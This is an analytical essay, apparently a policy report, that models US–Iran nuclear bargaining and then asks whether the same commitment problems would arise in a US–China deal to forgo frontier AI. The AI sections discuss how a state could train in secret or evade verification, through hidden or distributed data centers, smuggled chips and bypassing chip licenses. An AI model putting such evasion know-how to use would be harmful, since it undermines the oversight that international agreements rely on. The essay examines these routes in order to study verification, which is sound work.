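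Washington wants Iran to eliminate the stock and guarantee in writing that it will not resume enrichment. In May, Trump told reporters that 20 years would be long enough but that "the level of guarantee from them is not enough". Araghchi has the same complaint about the United States. According to the Hindustan Times, he would discuss the stock but would not let it leave the country, and he pointed out that fighting had resumed 15 days after the June agreement.

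Senior Iranian sources told Reuters in May that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, thought shipping the uranium abroad could expose Iran to further attack, as Davenport and Rostampour recount. This closely matches B's fear, in the model, of losing its option. But the uranium has been a poor deterrent so far, since Iran had it during both attacks and it was one of the reasons for them. It may protect Iran better now that nobody outside Iran knows where it is, though that also gives the United States and Israel a reason to keep looking for it.

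Russia has offered to take the uranium, as it did in 2015, and Vladimir Putin still considers this feasible, according to Báo Mới's *Iran 'vạch lằn ranh đỏ'*. A Russian promise to return the uranium if the United States withdrew from the agreement could ease Iran's fear. But there is no sign that Washington would accept this condition, and Iran would have to trust Russia to keep that promise during a crisis.

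Inspections have become part of the same dispute. Military action has twice followed IAEA findings, and Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks. In November, it also objected to a $20 million American reward for information about its nuclear work, saying the money could tempt inspectors to spy. Iran will not let inspectors into the damaged plants until the war has permanently ended and its conditions have been met, its deputy foreign minister said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Iran would have good reason to keep its remaining sites closed while American aircraft were striking its coast, whether or not it had a bomb program. The IAEA's board has to act on the missing information in either case. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports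 that the board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, the first such referral in 20 years.

The mediators have tried to shorten the exchange so that neither side is exposed for long. *Trump says no Iran deal* (Croucher, 2026) describes a two-day Qatari plan in which Washington would lift the blockade and release some frozen funds while Iran admitted inspectors to the bombed sites, and the strait would reopen on the second day. Under Iran's own two-day plan, as described in Yeni Şafak's *Araghchi*, the United States would first lift the blockade and remove sanctions, and Iran would reopen the strait within 48 hours. Washington would give up most of its leverage under this plan, while Iran would take little risk, because it could close the strait again and would not have to do anything about its uranium until later.

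### The position in December 2026

On December 1, Trump said that the United States was no longer looking for an agreement "in any way, shape, or form", because Iran had not lived up to its commitments (National Herald, *Trump says US no longer seeks agreement with Iran amid rising tensions*). Qatar said the same day that contacts among all the parties were continuing (IBTimes UK, *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*). Trump has changed his mind about a deal several times this year, so the talks may resume.

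Trump's current position resembles the second fear more closely than his 2018 decision did. American bombs have destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, and Iran has good reason to expect another attack if it rebuilds them. In the running example, A stops making concessions once B's option has lapsed in this way. Trump's government has chosen to put economic pressure on Iran, where consumer prices in October were 88.7 percent higher than a year earlier.

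But the United States is still spending money to restrain Iran, even if Iran receives none of it. In the example, A saves 0.189 per period by cutting the concession to 0.2, so a blockade that costs more than this is a bad substitute for a deal, even if it works. Swan, Schmitt and Bergman report in *Iran targets ships, downs US drones as Strait of Hormuz fighting escalates* that the United States has lost 69 large drones since February, each worth more than $20 million, and is running low on some missiles. By December 3, the US Navy had turned back 163 ships, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*, and Iran was still attacking vessels under American protection. The missing uranium also means that Washington cannot be sure the option has lapsed.

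Trump's threats give Iran little reason to expect that restraint would spare it from attack. According to Sky News Arabia's *عراجقي*, he said in late November that any new American attack would certainly hit Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz, and that Washington had seen no real activity there. He may have meant this as pressure for a deal, but Iran could equally conclude that leaving the site idle would not protect it.

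### Israel and the limits of a two-sided account

The two fears explain only part of this record. Fear of withdrawal shaped the failed talks of 2021 and 2022 and Iran's refusal to export its uranium. Fear of pocketing shaped the American objections to the expiry dates and to early oil sales. Neither fear explains the fight over shipping that ended the June memorandum, or why Trump left a working deal in 2018. American domestic politics better explains his withdrawal. The two sides also disagree about terms. If Iran will never accept a long suspension of enrichment and Washington will accept nothing less, better guarantees would not produce a deal.

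Israel is the largest omission from a model with one A and one B. By its terms, the memorandum covered the allies of both countries, but Netanyahu said it did not bind Israel. AFP's *Vance Hails 'Good Foundation' For Iran Deal After Direct Talks* (2026) reported that Israeli leaders intended to keep troops in southern Lebanon and remain free to respond to threats there. Netanyahu wants Iran to give up its entire nuclear program, and by December he was again calling for military action.

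Israel gets some benefit from Iran's restraint, but it does not control the American concessions and has made no promise of its own. Washington cannot make Israel safer by paying Iran more, and Israel may fear that Iran would spend the money on missiles. Iran therefore has to consider both whether the United States would keep a deal and whether it would restrain an ally that rejected it.

The United States has some power to restrain Israel, and in December Эксперт described the White House as holding it back from a new attack. That influence gives an American promise about Israel some credibility, but it also makes Iran tend to blame Washington for whatever Israel does. In June 2025, Israel struck first and the United States joined nine days later, so an Iranian negotiator would have to explain at home why the next promise was different.

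## Does the same problem arise when a state is asked to forgo frontier AI?

The same two fears arise when a government (A) asks a rival (B) to forgo frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. B could take the concessions and train frontier AI anyway, or A could stop providing them once B had fallen too far behind to respond. In AI, however, B's ability to build these systems can shrink or grow quickly even if B does nothing.

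In most discussions, A is the United States and B is China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead at about seven months.

### How the quantities in the model change

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a blog post, quotes the physicist R. Scott Kemp's estimate that a centrifuge plant for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Training a frontier AI model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). At tens of thousands of dollars each, 100,000 chips cost billions.

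The power B would gain from frontier AI is harder to estimate than the power it would gain from nuclear weapons. A first bomb changes B's position against A even if A has thousands. An AI system that matches A's two-year-old model may help B very little against A's current one, in which case A can ignore the threat. But if some future system let its owner disable the other side's defenses, B would gain so much that A might fight rather than make concessions. Nobody knows which case is more realistic.

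Using force to stop B's AI program may be harder than it first appears. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centers as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable, since an attacker can shut one down by hitting its cooling systems, transformers or generators. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that threats of sabotage may not deter states that can run AI projects in secret. An attack also has to come before training ends. Barnett points out that a finished model can run on a few chips, and B could copy it to other sites within hours. If B is China, it already has nuclear weapons, so a war could do A far more harm than in any of the earlier cases.

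| Quantity | In a nuclear deal | In an AI deal | Where the running example changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of building | Fairly stable | Rises as A advances, falls as methods improve | A pays nothing above 2.7 and lets B build below 0.27 |
| Power gained (B's chance of winning once armed) | One large jump | Unknown, and depends on A's own progress | B does not build below about 0.41; A attacks above about 0.63 |
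| Visibility | Small plants, but known materials | Very large sites at the frontier, small ones below it | If A would attack on a warning, a 63 percent chance of one deters B |
| A's cost of war | Varies with the rival | Very high against a nuclear-armed B | A attacks if the cost is below 0.17 per period |
| Speed at which the option lapses | Slow, unless B dismantles or A becomes willing to attack | Possibly a few years or less | B builds at once if it is sure its option will lapse |

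### Losing the option without dismantling anything

In a nuclear deal, A already has the weapon, and the weapon B would need to build hardly changes while B waits. In an AI deal, A may keep improving its own systems, so catching up can get harder for B each year even if B keeps all its data centers and engineers.

Suppose each period in the running example is a year and B's catch-up cost starts at 1 and rises by 20 percent a year. The third column of the table shows the payment that would restrain B if the cost stopped rising that year. The last column shows the payment A would have to make, if the cost kept rising, to leave B no worse off than if it had built earlier. For the first five years, that payment equals 0.5 plus the current year's cost, minus the previous year's cost divided by 0.9.

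| Year | B's catch-up cost | Payment if the cost stops rising | Payment if it keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.367 | 0.589 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.340 | 0.607 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.308 | 0.628 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 0.270 | 0.654 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 0.224 | 0.684 |
| 6 | 2.99 | 0.200 | 0.435 |

If A pays only for the leverage B still has, it pays the amounts in the third column. In year 0, B values these payments and the 0.2 a year that follows them at 2.20. Building at once is worth 3.5 to B, so it builds. A would have to pay the larger amounts in the last column because B loses leverage every year, just as if it were dismantling plants.

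A could afford those amounts, and through year 5 it would do better by paying them than by letting B build. But in year 6 the catch-up cost passes 2.7, and A can save 0.235 by paying 0.2 instead of 0.435. B can foresee this and would build in year 5, so A has no reason to pay that year. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier year, and the deal fails from the start, as it does when A is about to become willing to attack.

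A could prevent this by slowing down. If it stopped advancing in year 3, for example, a payment of 0.308 would be enough from then on. A's restraint would then be part of what B receives, and B would have to worry that A might start advancing again.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows that stopping creates the opposite problem. In this model, the follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by copying the leader, which closes a share s of the remaining gap G each month. If the leader halts and these rates stay constant, the follower catches up after this many months:

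(1/s) × ln(1 + sG/a)

Copying slows as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy, so catching up takes longer than the original lead. Gan assumes a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under these assumptions, copying accounts for about four-fifths of the follower's initial progress.

Suppose both sides pause but keep installing chips, with computing power doubling every six months. The gap between them stays the same, but a follower that secretly restarted would catch up faster. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after a year, and 5.74 months after two, leaving the leader less time to notice and respond. With the numbers Gan chose, a deal can last 18.9 months before the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring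 extends this to 31.8 months. These limits are only illustrative, since Gan had no evidence on how much the two governments would value survival or control.

A's speed therefore affects which fear is greater. B has reason to fear withdrawal if A races ahead, while A has more reason to fear pocketing if it halts. In principle, A could advance just fast enough to keep B's catch-up time steady, but B would have trouble distinguishing this from racing.

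A can also deliberately make it harder for B to catch up. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader, perhaps through better security, raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter instead, perhaps by restricting chip sales, raises it to 13.5 months. If A took such measures during a deal, B would have reason to treat them as attempts to remove its leverage.

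### Why catching up may get cheaper

Better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three similar estimates of the rate. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, found that the computation needed halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and another research group estimated about threefold.

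Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the computation needed falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by ten or more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It looks at the models that reached each capability level with the least computation up to that time, and finds that the computation needed halves every two months. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post thought 60-fold was too high, but that 3-fold was too low for a developer that is catching up.

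These estimates differ partly because the lower ones mostly cover the first and largest stage of training. They leave out later refinement and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. B benefits from these methods too, so the higher estimates may describe its position better. But B can distill only from models it can use, so A has some control over how much B gains from distillation.

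*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two innovations could explain most of the measured algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more when developers use more computing power. A state with a small cluster might therefore gain much less than these averages suggest.

In the running example, B's cost would fall from 1 to below 0.27 in about 14 months if it fell threefold each year, and in about four months if it fell 60-fold. At that point A would rather let B build than pay enough to stop it. This assumes that a fixed level of capability is enough for B. If B has to match A's newest systems, its costs can rise even while algorithms improve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites growth of about 4.1-fold a year in the computing power behind notable models. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, B could match last year's frontier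 with a third of the computation used then, but would need about four times last year's computation to match this year's frontier.

B may therefore become able to do serious damage even as it loses the ability to rival A. If A mainly fears a rival, it can soon stop making concessions. If it fears that B could use AI to design a biological weapon, B's threat becomes more believable every year, and A's fear that B will pocket its concessions never goes away.

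Published models lower the cost further. Developers of open-weight models release the weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capability index. On its furniture-assembly test, described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag was about seven months. *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. If the same is true of Epoch's index, the average lag is closer to eight months.

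Practical use gives some support to the smaller estimates. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that earned Anthropic much of its revenue. They add that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that attracted wide attention in January 2025.

Published models give B much of the frontier's capability even if it keeps its promise not to train. In the running example, these models lower B's building cost but also raise its strength without building. If that strength rose from 0.3 to 0.5, building its own system would add only 0.9 to B's later shares. B would not build at a cost of 1, so A would not need to pay for restraint. But the downloaded models would already let B demand 0.4 per period, which is more than A was paying under the original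 deal. A cannot prevent this gain in strength by paying B if companies elsewhere keep publishing models.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

If A's systems help A's researchers build better systems, B's catch-up cost could rise much faster than 20 percent a year. In the scenario Gan uses, research becomes ten times as productive between the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering and the point where it does research at the level of top human experts. The leader takes 18 months to get from the first point to the second, and covers the second half of the distance in about three months. If B expected this, it would have very little time to decide whether to build.

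These figures are assumptions about the future. Barnett says AI companies are racing to automate their research. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" that automation through international coordination. The letter suggests that many people close to the work take the possibility seriously, but it does not measure how much faster research has become.

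This is hard to measure because companies have been adding chips at the same time. The finding that much algorithmic progress depends on scale suggests that part of what looks like better research comes from more computing power. If chips are the main limit, automated researchers would speed up progress less than one would expect from their number. Gan partly accounts for this limit by assuming that four times the computing power only doubles the pace of research at a given capability.

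B's systems could speed up its research too, so acceleration would not necessarily favor A. A's lead would grow if only the best systems were good enough to help. If open-weight models could do much of the same research work, B might stay several months behind without falling further back.

### Can a state train in secret?

Large data centers are hard to hide because they need a lot of cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, which is enough to run about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. A program that searches satellite images found every site in its sample above that size but missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-meter container.

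A state that deliberately hid its chips could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes even an underwater site of 100,000 as technically possible, but the chips would need constant hands-on maintenance. Its builders would also risk detection if satellites were watching cable-laying ships.

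A hidden site needs chips that nobody is tracking. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-China deal, are more optimistic. They estimate that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large sites that states could declare, and argue that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. But 1 percent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, which could be enough to build a dangerous system, even if not the best in the world.

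The site B needs also shrinks over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and that chip performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, B could get the same result with about 27 megawatts after one year and less than 6 after two, which is too little for satellites to detect reliably. B could also spread the training across many small sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns is becoming more practical.

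Even when A finds a data center, it may not learn what B is doing there. As 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports, Epoch AI may analyze a building perfectly and still not know who uses it. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can test how far B has enriched the uranium, but inspectors at a data center would need access to the chips or their records to tell forbidden training from ordinary use.

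A centrifuge plant is easier to hide than a frontier data center because it is much smaller. Yet *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) credits international inspectors and national intelligence with keeping the odds of undetected proliferation low for much of the period after the Cold War. A may still find it easier to catch B training a model at today's frontier than building a small enrichment plant, but it could lose that advantage within a few years.

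Giving up a finished AI system is harder to verify than giving up a finished bomb. South Africa could destroy its weapons and show inspectors what remained of the program. Barnett argues that no one can yet prove every copy of a trained model is gone, because developers make many copies even during ordinary training. A late deal, in which B gives up something nearly complete, is therefore much riskier for A once B has finished training, since B could keep a copy.

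### Civilian value and private owners

A state that gives up nuclear weapons can still have nuclear energy, but the same general-purpose AI model can do both civilian and military work. Finke expects states considering a limit on AI to believe that unrestricted development would substantially raise economic growth. B would then want compensation for lost growth as well as for lost power.

In the running example, suppose B would gain civilian benefits worth 0.05 per period from having its own system. The smallest payment that restrains B rises by the same amount, from 0.389 to 0.439. A would concede at most 0.47, so a civilian benefit of more than about 0.08 would end the deal. A could give B access to A's systems, which might replace much of this benefit without A giving up much. But B's economy would then depend on systems that A could switch off.

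Restraint may also become harder to bear during the deal. Barnett expects economies and armed forces to become more dependent on AI, so a limit that seems bearable at first may seem much more burdensome a few years later. A limit on new training alone would be easier to accept, because people could keep using existing systems.

Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, so neither government fully controls what it is trading. An American company could publish a model and restore B's leverage while the US government tried to preserve its lead. A Chinese company could keep training after its government promised to stop, and Washington might doubt that Beijing was unaware. Barnett also expects companies to lobby against restraint, since their leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to profit from it. These companies could become spoilers of the kind Pauly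 describes, except that they also own what the governments are bargaining over.

Governments have some control over frontier AI companies, which need large sites, electricity and chips that states can regulate. This control weakens as the companies need less computing power.

### The objection that AI has no threshold

Some analysts reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy, a defense think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap (NIPP 2026). It describes AI as a general-purpose capability over which states compete through industry, computing power and talent. It also thinks China would benefit from slowing others down while speeding up its own work, which is a version of the fear that one side will pocket the other's concessions.

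The lack of a clear line is a real difficulty. No event shows that a state has dangerous AI in the way that a nuclear test shows it has a bomb. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed strict limits on training, which span a thousandfold range, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ computing operations. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the ability to restrain AI, agrees that there may be no visible point of no return.

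But Spaniel's model requires only that B can improve its bargaining position at a cost and that A can offer B something not to, so it doesn't depend on a line between having a weapon and not having one. The nuclear line is also less clear than it looks, since Iran gained leverage from enriched uranium without building a bomb. States can count chips and the factories that make them, even if they cannot measure AI capability directly.

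Gan replaces possession with a decisive lead, one long enough to give its holder a lasting advantage. If two equally capable states both pause, and one could gain a decisive lead by secretly making 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, Gan's numbers imply that a deal between them can last 12.4 months. If six months' worth were enough, no deal would be possible even at the start. The idea of a decisive lead therefore answers the objection in theory, but the result depends on how much progress such a lead requires, which neither government knows.

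Gradual progress also makes it harder for A to threaten force. In the running example, A would attack to prevent a single jump in B's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.65. Now suppose B advances in steps of 0.05 and A treats each step as the last. Tolerating the first step is worth 7.55 to A and attacking is worth 5, so A tolerates it. When B reaches 0.6, tolerating the last step is worth 4.55 and attacking is worth 2. A never prefers to attack, so B reaches 0.65. To prevent this, A would have to treat an early step as the start of the full rise to 0.65, and B would have to believe that A would attack over it.

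## What has been offered for restraint in AI, and which fear does each offer address?

An AI executive, several researchers and a few research institutes have proposed trading benefits for restraint in AI. None of them could deliver the benefits, but a government that wanted a deal would probably start from proposals like theirs.

Dario Amodei made one such proposal in a 2024 essay. A coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with a growing group of countries that supported its strategy for promoting democracy. The coalition's rivals would become isolated, and eventually they would do better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". Max Tegmark quotes this passage in a critical reply, *The Hopium Wars*.

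This order protects the coalition (A) against pocketing, because a rival (B) gets nothing until A is clearly stronger. But by then B has little leverage to make A keep its side of the bargain. Chinese leaders could also see an alliance for promoting democracy as a plan to remove them, much as the title of *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* implies. They would then have reason to doubt that giving up AI would end the pressure on them. Pauly finds the same doubt behind many failed threats.

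In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes a deal between the United States and its rivals. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In return, the rivals would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading the technology. The United States would make the offer only once it was clear that it would win the race decisively. Aschenbrenner thinks an earlier deal would be extremely unstable, because either side could secretly restart development and gain a lead of a few months, which might be enough to win.

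In the running example, B has lost its option to build by the time this offer arrives, so its only leverage is the harm it can do by fighting. War is still worth 0.2 per period to B if it has a 30 percent chance of winning. But Aschenbrenner also expects superintelligence to let its owner disable a rival's nuclear forces. If B's chance of winning fell to 10 percent, war would be worth nothing to it, and A would no longer need to give it anything.

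A would therefore have to make its offer when B had lost the race but could still hurt A, and keep the promise once B no longer could. B has good reason to doubt that A would do so. It may prefer to build faster, or to attack A's data centers before A pulls away, a temptation that Aschenbrenner himself expects to be strong.

### Membership in return for rules

Other proposals would bring states into an agreement before anyone has won. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggests a club led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and deny chips and cloud computing to states outside the club. Poorer members could choose from cash, training, cheap access to advanced models, help adapting them, and computing capacity to run them. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware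 and software.

O'Keefe warns that a member could pocket the benefits by leaving with the chips and model weights it had received. The terms do less to protect recipients against the benefits being withdrawn, although he wants recipients to help write the commitments on sharing. He also notes that arms control bodies have long been short of money, so the benefits could shrink without any government deciding to break the deal.

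Expulsion is a serious threat only while the club controls the chips. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the chip supply chain's value. China is trying to build its own supply chain, and the more it succeeds, the less it would lose by staying out of the club.

MIRI's governance team has drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would both stop large-scale AI training (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025)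 into a declared and monitored facility. Other states could gain security and access to AI infrastructure by joining, and might face sanctions if they refused.

A's main concession here is its own restraint, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead. A's restraint keeps B from falling steadily behind while B complies, and makes B less dependent on A's payments. But it also makes A more vulnerable to pocketing, because in Gan's model a cheating follower can catch up when the leader halts.

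The draft would be harder to enforce against the United States and China, its two most important members, than against anyone else. Those two countries would initially make up its Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. Inspectors would need the council's approval to visit a suspicious site at short notice, so as written, either country could block such visits to its own sites. Each would also gather its own intelligence. A state with credible evidence of a breach could use sabotage or military strikes as a last resort, without the council's prior approval. A serious dispute between the two countries could therefore move from suspicion to force with few steps in between.

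Scher and colleagues try to limit this danger with an assurance. A state that used force would have to name its targets, say publicly what would end the attack, and stop once the threat was gone. It could not use the breach as a pretext to change a government or take territory. A government that remembered Libya would want such a clause, but it would still have to rely on the attacker's word. The clause also would not cover a war over something else.

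In Daniel Kokotajlo's "Plan A", as described in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China would slow AI development under verification instead of halting it. They would also make their AI work highly transparent and spread the technology widely. Kokotajlo has in mind about a decade of slower development and thinks economies might still double in size every year. Both countries would give up much less than under a halt, so each would need less compensation. But they would be promising to limit the pace of development, and inspectors would have to judge whether continuing work complied.

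| Proposal | What A gives | What B gives up | When B receives it | If B cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI's benefits | Competing with the coalition | After A has military superiority | It faces a stronger coalition |
| Aschenbrenner | Non-interference and peaceful benefits | Spreading the technology and ignoring safety rules | After A's victory is certain | A enforces the rules from its lead |
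| O'Keefe | Model access, computing capacity, training or cash | Unregulated frontier AI | During membership | Expulsion and loss of supplies |
| Scher and colleagues | Its own halt, plus benefits for other states | Large training runs and some research | While both sides comply | Sanctions, loss of hardware or force |

### What B could keep

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) sort the possible benefits into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the money AI earns. They suggest making access conditional on safety commitments. What B would keep after breaking those commitments depends heavily on which benefit it received.

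Delivered chips are the riskiest concession for A because it cannot recall them and may be unable to stop B from training with them. In the running example, suppose A gives B enough chips to cover half the cost of building its own system. B's remaining cost falls from 1 to 0.5, which raises the payment A must make to restrain B from 0.389 to 0.444. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing technology narrows the gap so much that a lagging state joins a race it would otherwise have avoided. However, chips wear out and become outdated, so A keeps some influence by supplying replacements until B can make its own chips.

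B can also spend cash on data centers, but it can buy frontier chips only if someone will sell them. Cash is therefore safer for A than chips while export controls work. If smugglers can supply B, or B's own chip factories improve, paying cash becomes more like delivering chips.

With hosted access, B's people use A's models over the internet while the models stay on A's servers. A can end the arrangement in a day. B never holds the weights, although it can save the models' answers and use them for distillation. Hosted access therefore eases A's fear of pocketing but leaves B exposed to withdrawal. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that had planned around such a benefit could be more vulnerable after losing it than it was before receiving it. If B's hospitals and tax offices depended on A's models, A could threaten to switch them off in an unrelated dispute, such as one over fishing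 rights.

A could also give B the weights of an older model. B could run it on its own machines indefinitely, so it would not have to fear losing it, and A would give away little if the model was well behind its best. This would suit B if it mainly wanted better public services, but not if it feared A's newest systems. An older model could also still help someone misuse biology or attack computer networks.

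### Would A go on providing access?

Once B is too far behind to catch up, A gains less by withdrawing a concession if it gives up little to provide it. Suppose hosted access is worth 0.15 per period to B, but A gives up only 0.03 to provide it because A has already developed the model. To give B the equivalent of 0.389, A can provide this access and 0.239 of the prize. A then gains only about 0.069 per period by cutting B back to 0.2, or 0.69 in total, compared with 1.89 under the original deal.

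This also makes A's reputation more valuable. A now keeps 7.31 under each such deal, so it loses about 2.01 whenever another state reacts to a withdrawal by building its own system. A would lose more from one such reaction than it gained by cutting B off, whereas under the original terms it took three.

American companies could add to this protection, since they would lose customers if their government ended access. Dennis and colleagues expect benefit-sharing to help frontier companies win market share abroad. But if American companies ran short of computing capacity, serving B would cost more because the same chips could serve someone else. Even if access costs little to provide, A might want to cut B off for other reasons. The more B depends on access, the more A can demand for continuing it, and Dennis and colleagues list such coercion among the main problems with benefit-sharing.

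### Chips that need a license

A remotely licensed chip would work fully only while it received regular authorization. A could deliver such chips and let the license lapse if B began forbidden training. If B could not bypass this control, its cost of building in the example would stay at 1 after the delivery, because it could not count on using the chips for its own system.

B would have the machines on its own territory and could keep its data at home. But A would still control the switch, so B would be almost as exposed to withdrawal as with hosted access. B's engineers would also have plenty of time alone with the hardware to look for a way around the lock.

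O'Keefe considers on-chip controls speculative and doubts they would withstand a well-resourced attacker. Scher and colleagues discuss related controls that would let inspectors monitor chips remotely. Drawing on a 2024 study, they estimate that versions able to resist a state secretly trying to defeat them would take two to five years to develop. Chipmakers might then need about four more years to produce new chips with these controls. Adding them to existing chips might take one or two years, if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Weaker controls might be ready within months. As of November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since the study.

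A license could protect both sides if A did not control it alone. A third party could renew it while B complied and release a permanent key if A withdrew the promised benefits. This would work like having a custodian return uranium to B after A breaks the deal, except that a key can reach B in seconds, while A might intercept a uranium shipment.

B would need to know that the chip had no second, hidden switch. Its experts would have to examine the design to find out, but the manufacturer would want to keep the design secret. A would worry about the custodian's judgment, because nobody could take the permanent key back after a mistaken release.

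### Remedies from the nuclear cases

#### Computing capacity under seal

The MIRI draft would leave large data centers in place and in private hands, with inspectors checking how people use them. Scher and colleagues consider the objection that this gives a cheater too short a breakout time. If states took existing chips and chip factories out of service, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild, but Scher and colleagues keep the chips so that people can go on using safe AI systems.

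Leaving the chips in place would also protect B, which could resume training if A broke the agreement. This protection works only if A has also stopped training, because otherwise B's idle chips would become less useful every year. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips so that they could tell permitted use from forbidden training. This requires no new hardware but could expose commercial and military secrets.

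#### A stake in a shared facility

Several proposals offer states a share in a joint AI project in place of their own projects. Under *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a treaty organization would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would share the benefits. The Frontier AI Collaborative, proposed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), would build or acquire AI systems and distribute them, but would not have a monopoly on development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists joint laboratories and benefit-sharing among the ways to attract signatories.

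A stake protects B only if A cannot lock B out, and the host government could seize the facility. The members could put it in a neutral country, but one of them might still copy the weights and leave. Cryptographers can already split a digital key so that several holders must cooperate to use it. That would protect stored weights, but whoever controls the machines that run the model may be able to extract them. The members would therefore need secure hardware that all of them trusted, which raises the same difficulties as licensed chips.

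Staffing is another problem. *Multinational AGI Consortium* recommends recruiting internationally but screening candidates for security risks. If this screening kept B's scientists away from sensitive work, B would own part of a project it could not properly monitor.

#### Delivery in stages

States could start with what they can already verify. Scher and colleagues outline a schedule in which states declare and centralize data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, and those above 10,000 within another 30 days. A could release some of B's benefits after each step. Intelligence agencies probably know the largest sites already, so these steps would need little new technology.

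The later steps are harder because inspectors would have much more trouble finding small sites. Beginning with the big sites would also give the owners of small ones time to hide their chips. If A held back much of the payment until inspectors had found the small sites, B might wait years for it, and A might never feel sure enough to pay.

Better algorithms would also make any fixed training limit less restrictive each year. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council agrees. Requiring the council's agreement protects both members from a rule they never accepted, though it lets either of them keep an outdated limit in force.

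#### Guarantors

The states that supply essential parts of the chip industry are possible guarantors. O'Keefe notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and that TSMC in Taiwan makes 90 percent of advanced AI chips. Their governments could promise to supply B if A withdrew and to stop if B cheated. But these governments depend on the United States for much of their security, and American export rules restrict what their companies can sell, so China would have little reason to rely on them in a dispute with Washington.

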